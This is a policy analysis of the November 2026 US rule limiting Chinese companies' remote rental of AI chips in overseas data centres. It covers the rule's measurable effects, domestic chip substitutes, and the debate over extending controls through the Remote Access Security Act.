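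The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of it were three-year rentals at the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, it would cover about 155,000 B200s, or 350,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a third of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the figure includes both cancellations and delays, and the delays may end when BIS grants licences. Some of the business may also have been for customers with no link to China.

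There is no public count of licence applications or approvals. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply. A count of applications would not fully measure the rules' effect, since a provider that cuts its Chinese customers' access to below 12 million TPP does not need to apply.

Rental prices are another possible sign, but the rules could push them in either direction. A data centre operator in Johor that loses Chinese customers may have to rent out its chips more cheaply. But if new servers cannot reach Johor, the chips already there become scarcer and may cost more to rent. If both happened, the average price for the region could stay the same.

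Chinese companies have mostly described effects they expect. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to advanced compute could lengthen the development of a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Given the timing, neither was reporting chips already lost. Both were speaking to investors, so they had reason to disclose a serious problem, but also reason to offer the rule as an excuse for later delays.

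### Other changes in 2026

Even a measured fall in rentals would be hard to attribute to the rule, because several other restrictions came shortly before it. In May, BIS confirmed that the headquarters test applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Expands AI Chip Export Controls to Overseas Subsidiaries of Chinese Companies*, industry sources thought hundreds of thousands of chips might have reached China-related companies in the previous year. If subsidiaries stopped buying chips in June, some may have rented more instead, which would have raised rentals just before the November rule.

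By mid-July Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers it would sell to, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. Nvidia also checked buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more closely. Operators that lost their supply in July would have had fewer new chips to rent out by the winter, with or without a new rule. The investigation of Megaspeed and the dispute over Jensen Huang gave Nvidia further reasons for caution in November.

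Chinese companies may also have acted before the rule. Reuters reported on 12 November that they were scrambling to secure capacity overseas. Similarly, newspapers reported plans for controls on high-bandwidth memory six months before the US government acted, and Rhodium Group says Huawei had ample time to build a stockpile. If companies signed extra rental contracts in early November, comparing later use with that month would exaggerate the rule's effect, and comparing it with the previous spring might hide the effect.

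### Did controls on chip sales push companies towards renting?

Kok and colleagues report that Chinese companies rented more compute overseas after Washington began restricting chip exports in 2022. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), a Chinese company sent engineers to Malaysia with hard drives. It would have had little reason to do so if it could have bought the same chips for a site in Shanghai.

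Jensen Huang's testimony to the US Senate in early December supports this explanation. A senator asked whether a Chinese company that remotely used advanced chips in Singapore could develop materially different AI from one that owned them. Huang said there was basically no difference, according to Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. If renting chips is as useful as buying them, a company that cannot buy them will probably rent.

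The timing does not show how much of the increase the controls caused. Demand for AI compute grew everywhere after 2022, and American developers rented more of it too. Chinese companies with users in Southeast Asia would have wanted some chips near those users even without the controls.

A better test would be to make purchases legal again and see whether rentals fall. The United States partly did this when it began permitting H200 sales to China. But China's government has urged companies to use Chinese-made chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China. Companies therefore never had a free choice between buying and renting, so their rush for overseas capacity in November does not show which they would have preferred.

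Much also depends on whether Beijing allows the 600,000 H200s into China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the shipment equaled the low end of ChinaTalk's range for all rented compute. If the chips entered, they could make up for a large part of any loss from the November rule.

### Can Chinese-made chips replace rented ones?

According to Huxiu, Reuters reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented compute to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget. ByteDance may spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers. Reuters relied on four unnamed people, and the companies did not comment.

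Whether the money buys enough chips depends on what Chinese factories can produce. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 per cent below an H100. At that level, replacing a million rented H100s would take between 2.2 million and 4 million Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate for the compute from all Chinese-made chips is about 900,000 H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies would have to produce more compute than they had made in total by spring 2026.

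SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, already runs at 98 per cent of capacity, according to Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. Ho said buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. AI companies also compete with phone and car makers for SMIC's production.

SMIC can increase its output without a new factory if fewer of its chips are defective. Rhodium Group cites a report that the proportion of usable chips on SMIC's line for Huawei's AI processors rose from 20 to 40 per cent in about a year, which would double the number of usable chips from the same amount of silicon. Another doubling would take the proportion to 80 per cent, after which reducing defects could add little more.

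Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Chip supply limits even a site this large. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of energy.

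The comparison suggests that a Chinese company that loses a large cluster in Malaysia will have trouble finding another of the same size at home, even if it has the money and the power supply. But it covers only one site in each country, so it doesn't mean that China has 7 per cent of American compute. It also leaves out rented chips, and Epoch AI published it before the November rule.

Domestic chips are more useful for some work than others. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said the system already served live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a chatbot. An earlier SemiAnalysis article on Huawei's production found that DeepSeek served most of its output from Western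 chips. Its reliance on them for inference may have fallen since.

Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. According to the same SemiAnalysis article, using them had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Developers are trying to reduce this problem by designing models with Chinese chips in mind from the start. MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, did so with M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters released in early December. MiniMax may still have trained M4 on other chips, since a developer can design a model to run on one kind of chip and train it on another.

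Chinese companies could also replace rentals in Malaysia with other foreign chips. SemiAnalysis expects them to train more at home and run more of their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The licence threshold makes it easier to run models overseas than to train them there. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without any of the ten providers needing a licence. It could run a chatbot this way, since separate data centres can answer different users, but could not easily train one large model.

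The United States is another possible location. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* that CBS News found Nvidia had sold some of its most advanced chips to at least two Chinese-controlled companies in the country. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose with a parent in Shenzhen, and the other is Aivres, the server maker in the Jakarta deal. The US government has not accused either of wrongdoing. These sales came before the November rule could have had much effect, so they show that the option exists but not that customers have moved.

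Smuggling is harder to measure. Nanos and colleagues write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. As part of their evidence, they cite trade data in which China's server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's server exports to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The gap also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But if operators in Malaysia are selling chips they can no longer rent to Chinese companies, some of those chips could reach China, where the same customers could keep using them.

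### Fewer rented chips, less compute and weaker models

A rule on remote access could lead Chinese companies to rent fewer chips, have less total compute, or build weaker models than they otherwise would. They could rent fewer chips without having less compute if they replace the rented chips, and they could have less compute without building weaker models if they make better use of what remains.

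Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese companies to be renting the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later, Kok and colleagues report. Garcia Herrero cites the institute's estimate that rentals make up 23 per cent of China's compute in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent by 2027. If these figures can be combined, they imply a total of about 4.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million at the end of 2027. The table shows how the 2027 total would change if rentals stopped growing or ended.

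| End of 2027 | Rented abroad (millions) | Other compute (millions) | Total (millions) | Compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection without the rule | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 | |
| Rentals stay at one million | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | About a fifth lower |
| Rentals end and nothing replaces them | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | About a third lower |
| Rentals end and other chips replace half | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | About a sixth lower |

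In every row, Chinese companies have more compute at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, but less than they had expected. The total alone would show the growth but not the shortfall. Counting only rentals in the last row would overstate the loss, because it would show a fall of 2.8 million, twice the actual loss of compute.

The table depends heavily on the assumption, in its second column, that compute from other sources grows by almost 80 per cent in a year. Growth may be much slower, because SMIC has little spare capacity and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. If other compute did not grow and rentals ended, the total would fall to about 3.3 million, below the level at the end of 2026.

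It is even less certain that reducing a developer's compute makes its models worse. Suppose a Chinese developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 40,000 for training and 60,000 to serve its users. If it loses 30,000 rented chips, it can keep training at the same scale by halving its capacity for users. Its next model might be as good as planned, but the developer would have to answer fewer requests, raise its prices or make its service more efficient. It can make this trade only if the remaining chips are suited to training. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly train abroad and run simpler work on domestic chips, so for them the rule may remove the chips that are hardest to replace.

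Better methods can make up for some of the lost compute. DeepSeek's models from the winter of 2024–25 needed far less compute than comparable American ones. Rhodium Group considers such savings a complement to large amounts of compute, because a developer with more chips can adopt the same methods and get better results. DeepSeek has called its limited access to chips a significant obstacle. Chinese models can therefore improve every year and still be weaker than they would have been with more chips.

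Any effect on models will also take time to appear. Developers spend months training and testing a model, so the models they release in early 2027 will have relied largely on chips they had before the rule. M4 came out two weeks after the rule took effect, which is too soon to show whether the rule is working.

Some developers may lose much more than others. Ho expects large companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, because they invested early in data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from these larger rivals. China's total compute could recover while the start-ups' models fell behind.

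### A model of how long controls last

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how long controls can delay access to an AI capability that someone has already demonstrated. In its model, each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. The cost falls as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors want to acquire the capability each year. Controls on exports or cloud access raise the cost and delay actors for whom the value and cost are close.

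Invented numbers can illustrate such a delay. Suppose the cost of reproducing a model halves every year and a rule doubles it. An actor that could have afforded to reproduce the model in 2027 has to wait until 2028. If the rule quadruples the cost, the actor has to wait until 2029. In general, the delay is the halving time multiplied by log₂(m), where m is the factor by which the rule raises the cost. With a halving time of one year, each further year of delay requires m to double.

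Sytsma concludes that such controls gain a limited amount of time. They gain more if the cost of enforcement grows slowly as the number of actors increases. That condition is hard to meet under the November rule, because a provider has to trace the owners of every large customer and BIS has to check the result.

The framework is stylised and fits small groups better than the largest Chinese companies. A group that can barely afford to train a dangerous model may give up if compute costs twice as much. ByteDance was ready to use a project worth more than $2.5 billion, so a higher price alone would probably not stop it. A rule restricts such a company mainly by limiting how many chips it can get at any price. ByteDance also wants to build new models, while the actors in Sytsma's framework want to reproduce an existing capability.

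### Separating a share from a customer rule

A limit on the share of chips placed in a location would affect where providers install them, while a rule on customers would affect who rents them. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher would need monthly or quarterly data on each provider's compute in each country and how much of it companies with a Chinese parent use.

The second figure has to cover the whole world. Suppose a share limit leads an American provider to reduce the number of chips in Malaysia that it rents to a Chinese customer from 30,000 to 10,000, and the customer then rents 20,000 in Texas. Malaysian records would show a fall of two-thirds, but the customer would have as much compute as before.

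If a government brought in shares again, it would be most useful to compare providers close to their limit in a country with providers far below it. Both would face the same local demand, power prices and chip shortages, so if only the providers near the limit slowed their building, the share would be the likely reason. Researchers could then check those providers' worldwide rentals to Chinese companies to see whether the slowdown had reduced the companies' use. Researchers could use providers' old orders to make a weaker version of this comparison for January to May 2025, when the shares were expected but not in force.

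The November rule offers better opportunities to measure the effect on use, because its two main restrictions do not always apply together. In Malaysia, suppliers to an American-owned data centre need a licence only if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold, while suppliers to a Malaysian-owned one need a licence even if it serves only local banks.

If rentals to Chinese companies fell at American-owned data centres but rentals to local banks did not, the customer rule would be the likely cause. If Malaysian-owned data centres also lost local customers, the country requirement would explain at least part of their decline. Nvidia's halt to shipments complicates these comparisons because it may affect buyers that the rule exempts.

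Countries outside the group of five provide a further check. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. Exporters need no licence to send chips to a company in either country that serves only local customers, so the country requirement could not cause a fall in rentals there by Chinese companies.

Contract sizes could show whether customers are avoiding the rule. If many Chinese companies that used to rent 1,000 or 2,000 H100s began to rent 700 or 750, providers would probably be keeping them just under the threshold. A sudden increase in work that providers describe as recommender systems would also be suspicious, because that work is exempt.

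BIS will receive some of these data. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies must file monthly reports to use their exemption in the five countries. Those reports should show how many chips arrive, though not necessarily who rents them. Licence applications before 17 February could provide a first count of existing large rentals to Chinese companies, but only from providers that apply. To measure the change, BIS would also need figures from providers that cut off their Chinese customers instead.

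## Should Congress extend the controls to all rented compute?

A provider in Malaysia now needs a licence before it starts renting 30,000 H100s to a Chinese company, but a provider in Texas can rent the same chips to that company without one. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap by giving it power over remote access as well as the movement of chips. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had still not voted on its version in July, and the annual defence bill, which could have enacted it, appears to leave it out.

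### Why the November rule does not cover data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, and none of these happens when Nvidia sells chips to a provider in Texas. This holds even if a factory in Taiwan assembled the servers, because a reexport is a shipment between two foreign countries and these servers are entering the United States. When a customer in Shanghai later connects to them, the provider is supplying a service rather than exporting a chip.

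BIS presented the rule as a measure against rentals through third countries and did not claim that it covered domestic rentals. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States under both Presidents Biden and Trump.

A few older restrictions do apply in Texas. For example, giving a foreign customer remote access to controlled technology can be an export, according to the law firm Freshfields' alert *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). But renting 30,000 chips to a Shanghai customer to train a chatbot would not break these rules.

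Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. Six months later BIS adopted a rule that restricted only foreign data centres.

A residency requirement would add to the problem by keeping more chips in the United States, where BIS has the least power over rentals. A provider that lost Chinese customers in Malaysia could offer them some of those chips. If Congress gave BIS power over domestic rentals, the requirement would instead help enforcement, because American officials could inspect the buildings that hold the chips, demand records and collect fines.

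BIS might close part of the gap without Congress. American companies can currently receive chips in Malaysia and four other countries without a licence, and BIS could limit that exclusion to companies that also follow the November rule in their American data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly attached conditions on training to universal status. But a provider whose chips are all in the United States would have no reason to accept such a condition.

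### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Export Control Reform Act gives the President power over exports, reexports and transfers, and BIS exercises that power by delegation. The Remote Access Security Act would extend it to remote access.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network from another location. According to Freshfields, the bill also requires knowledge that the item is being accessed remotely, or at least negligence about it. A cloud provider could seldom deny knowing this, since remote use is its business. It would have more trouble identifying its customers.

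Under this definition, the location of the data centre no longer matters. Engineers in Shanghai who log in to a cluster in Texas are using it remotely, just as they would be if it were in Jakarta. Staff of a Chinese company's American subsidiary who work beside the machines are not remote users, but if the subsidiary gave its parent in Shenzhen a login, the parent's use would count as remote.

Passing the act would not by itself stop any rental, because BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which chips, countries or customers to restrict. BIS could extend the 12 million TPP threshold to American data centres, choose a higher one, or do nothing. Tan expects providers to have to verify their buyers and end users if BIS uses the power, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against providers at home and abroad.

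The act would also give the November rule a stronger legal basis. BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, which would avoid any dispute over whether a new Chinese customer changes a chip's end use. It could also require licences for rentals under contracts that began before the rule.

### How the House and Senate texts differ

The House passed H.R. 2683. The Senate's companion bill, S. 3519, is narrower in three ways.

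| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Foreign persons generally | Governments, companies and people linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Which items | Anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Which services | Access through a network, apparently including finished software | Rented infrastructure |

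According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Senate text covers a "foreign person of concern". This means the government of one of those four countries, including Hong Kong and Macau, an entity located or headquartered there, or a person subject to its jurisdiction. The November rule covers more countries because it applies to all of Country Group D:5. For example, it covers a customer based in Cyprus, but the Senate text does not.

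The summary of the Senate definition also has no test for the customer's ultimate parent. If a Beijing company has a subsidiary headquartered in Singapore, BIS would have to show that the subsidiary is subject to Chinese jurisdiction. The November rule already covers that subsidiary because of its parent. Ownership would not matter under the House text, because a Singapore company is a foreign person.

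IAPS's main criticism concerns cloud services, which engineers commonly divide into three types. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines and installs its own software. It doesn't cover platform as a service, in which the provider also manages the underlying software and the customer brings code and data, or software as a service, in which the customer uses a finished program, such as an online chatbot.

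A Chinese developer that would need permission to train a model on 10,000 H100s rented as bare machines could therefore train it on the same chips without permission through a managed training service. The provider might have to change little more than the product it sold. IAPS recommends extending the controls to platforms, including any managed service on which a customer can train, adapt or run an AI model, while still covering only items on the Commerce Control List.

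Adding finished software would extend the bill from chips to AI models. IAPS thinks the House text probably does this already. BIS could then restrict a foreign company that sends questions to an American model without renting any chips. The bill could also affect remote use of chip-design software.

In 2026, the Commerce Secretary sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence to export, reexport or transfer two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence. It described an export as sending the model out of the country, and IAPS found it unclear whether using a model over the internet counted. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests it thought that such use did count.

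The objection to the House text is that it would give the executive branch power over ordinary online software used by foreigners who pose no particular risk. IAPS shares this concern but does not consider it decisive. If officials are already restricting models under provisions written for another purpose, Congress could use the bill to define what they may control.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

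An earlier version passed the House in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, then stalled in the Senate. In July 2026 Freshfields thought the current bill had a meaningful chance of passing, either on its own or as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. The firm cited the House vote and the bill's Senate sponsors from both parties.

Negotiators released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House Rules Committee was due to take it up on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site, lists three export-control measures in the bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. They concern sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, smuggling, and exports of chipmaking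 equipment. The article does not mention the Remote Access Security Act.

If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and the House will have to vote on it again. Meanwhile, the three other measures could increase demand for rentals in the United States. A Chinese company that can neither buy nor smuggle Blackwell chips has more reason to rent them, and the Chip Security Act's location checks are for exported chips, so they would not cover chips in Texas.

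In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a much milder bill in the House. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill might help a provider that worries about disclosing customer information. But providers would have to choose to report their own paying customers. Most rentals to Chinese companies in the United States are also lawful, so it is not obvious what a provider would report.

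### Reactions to the November rule

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" and said China had exploited such loopholes for years. The title overstates the rule's reach, since Chinese companies can still rent compute in the United States. Moolenaar's own bill in June concerned those rentals.

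China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the same day that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing had also criticised the three measures in the defence bill in July, when lawmakers were moving to add them.

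Malaysia's government has told data-centre operators to comply with the controls, but its prime minister has refused to extend American conditions to companies from China or elsewhere. Malaysia can hold both positions only as long as the United States enforces the controls itself and does not expect Malaysian officials to police rentals by Chinese companies.

Nvidia's most visible response was to halt server shipments. The rule gives American cloud providers an advantage over foreign rivals in the five countries and does not restrict their domestic data centres, but it limits their business with Chinese customers abroad.

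A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, also criticized the rule's authorship, telling Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This matters for the bill too, because Congress would be giving a new power to a bureau that did not draft the first rule on the subject.

### The case for controlling all rentals

Supporters argue that it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over a network. Mike Lawler, the House sponsor of the act, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in American export controls, according to Tan. Jensen Huang gave the argument some support when he told the Senate that there was basically no difference between owning advanced chips and using them remotely.

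Renting differs from exporting in one way that matters to a regulator, since a provider can disconnect a customer but nobody can disconnect chips in a warehouse in Shenzhen. BIS reviews exports of H200s to China case by case, so a consistent policy would treat rentals of H200s at least as favourably rather than ban them. Consistency is a much stronger argument against treating cluster locations differently, as the rules now do, because a company in Shanghai gets the same computing from a cluster in Texas as from one in Johor.

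The security argument for extending the controls is that AI has become important to warfare and intelligence, so any large supply of compute could help an adversary's armed forces. Tan notes that cloud customers can rent the same kinds of chips that the Pentagon uses in work on automated targeting. The House Select Committee has warned that organisations aligned with China are exploiting this gap in the controls.

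However, all the known rentals are abroad, where the November rule now applies, so they do not show how much compute Chinese companies get in the United States. There is also no published case of military use, though supporters can reply that a control should take effect before such use becomes common.

Another argument for extending the controls is that it would give the United States more leverage in negotiations with China. The Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending export rules it had just expanded. Chips are worth less in such a negotiation if Chinese companies can rent the ones they aren't allowed to buy. Tan suggests that blocking rentals would make export licences more valuable, particularly for chips slightly better than China's own. The act might help even if BIS never wrote a regulation, because the administration could threaten to write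 one.

Supporters also want to protect American AI developers. If Chinese companies can train on the best American chips, they may match American models sooner and at lower cost, then compete for the same customers. Nvidia argues instead that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Techkoll reports that Huang recently defended selling older generations of chips to China with this argument.

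Both effects are plausible, but they benefit different companies. A Chinese developer that writes its software for Nvidia's chips is likely to remain an Nvidia customer, but that doesn't help OpenAI if the developer's model takes OpenAI's customers. Nvidia's argument also depends on Chinese companies being free to keep using its chips, but Beijing is pressing them to use domestic ones whatever Washington does.

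### The case against

Restricting rentals costs providers revenue. At the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, a million H100-equivalents would earn about $12 billion a year. Customers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on cloud services worldwide, so the industry could absorb the loss, though a provider in Johor with one large Chinese tenant might not be able to. The November rule already puts most of that $12 billion at risk. The act's additional cost would come from rentals in the United States, for which nobody has a figure. If American companies rented one per cent of their chips to Chinese customers, they would earn just under $2 billion a year from them at the same price.

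The loss would be far larger if BIS restricted all foreign customers. Such a rule would spare providers from tracing each customer's parent company, but it would also cut off banks in Jakarta and hospitals in Oslo. The House text would let BIS go much further toward such a rule than the Senate text would.

Some analysts expect foreign data centres to turn to Chinese suppliers so that they would not have to pay for customer checks or refuse business. Tan takes the risk seriously in Southeast Asia, where forecasters expect the market for shared data-centre space to grow 42 per cent faster than elsewhere over the next five to seven years. Countries that adopted Chinese chips might adopt Chinese technical standards too. Techkoll reports that Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, with American and Chinese technology.

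For now, Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand at home, so an operator in Johor that wanted 10,000 Huawei chips would probably wait a long time. The argument will become stronger if Chinese production grows. It hardly applies to American data centres, whose operators will not replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's if they lose a Chinese tenant.

Rentals in the United States may also be useful to American intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Providers generally do not monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so. If a Chinese developer trained a model in Texas, the government could learn how large the model was and how quickly the work was progressing.

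Tan makes this argument but doesn't claim to know how valuable the intelligence is. Tan also thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States to avoid American surveillance, which suggests that the intelligence has had little value so far. The November rule may change that. If it drives those companies from Malaysia to Texas, American agencies would have more to observe, and Congress would lose more intelligence by closing the gap. A company that expected surveillance could still keep its most sensitive work on chips in China.

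Another reason for restraint is that the government may get only one chance to cut off rented compute. Tan gives this as the reason rentals went unregulated under both Biden and Trump: Washington could cut off access quickly if China's AI became more dangerous, but acting early would give China time to build its own chips first. This argument was stronger in May 2026 than it is now, because BIS has since acted against foreign data centres. Licensing also need not be a one-time cutoff, since BIS can approve one rental, refuse another and change its policy later. Congress could pass the act and let BIS hold the domestic restriction in reserve.

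China might retaliate. In 2025, its Commerce Ministry imposed sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, partly because of American tariffs and partly because the United States had extended its controls to subsidiaries in which listed Chinese companies held a majority. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need, so it can do serious damage again. This danger is a reason to be careful about timing, but it applies to almost any effective control, and the November rule has already provoked a threat of countermeasures. It is hard to judge how much more strongly Beijing would object to a restriction on rentals inside the United States.

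Host governments object that the United States is regulating businesses on their soil. Customer checks can cost their data centres revenue and strain their relations with China, and the Biden administration's chip controls angered allies as well as adversaries. The strength of this objection also depends on location. Malaysia has good grounds to complain when the United States decides whom a Malaysian company may serve in Johor, but much weaker grounds when the company is American and the data centre is in Texas.

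Several of the objections therefore apply mainly to controls abroad, which the United States has already adopted, and less to the part that only Congress can clearly authorise. The loss of intelligence is the exception. The breadth of the House text is also a reason for caution, though lawmakers could amend the bill to narrow it.

### How BIS might use the power

A regulation under the act could be narrow. Tan proposes that BIS begin with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, require strict identity checks for them, and audit customers who use more than a set amount of compute. When reviewing licences, BIS could examine only clusters large enough to train a frontier model. It could also limit the controls to chips that need an export licence, which would exempt video streaming, file storage and most other cloud services.

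Such a threshold would be more than 40 times the one in the November rule. A cluster needs about 32,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, to perform 10^26 operations in three months, while 760 now require a licence abroad. If BIS set the domestic threshold at that level and left the foreign one unchanged, a Chinese company could rent 20,000 H100s in Texas freely but would need a licensed provider to rent 1,000 in Johor. BIS would have to use the same threshold in both places to remove the advantage of renting in the United States.
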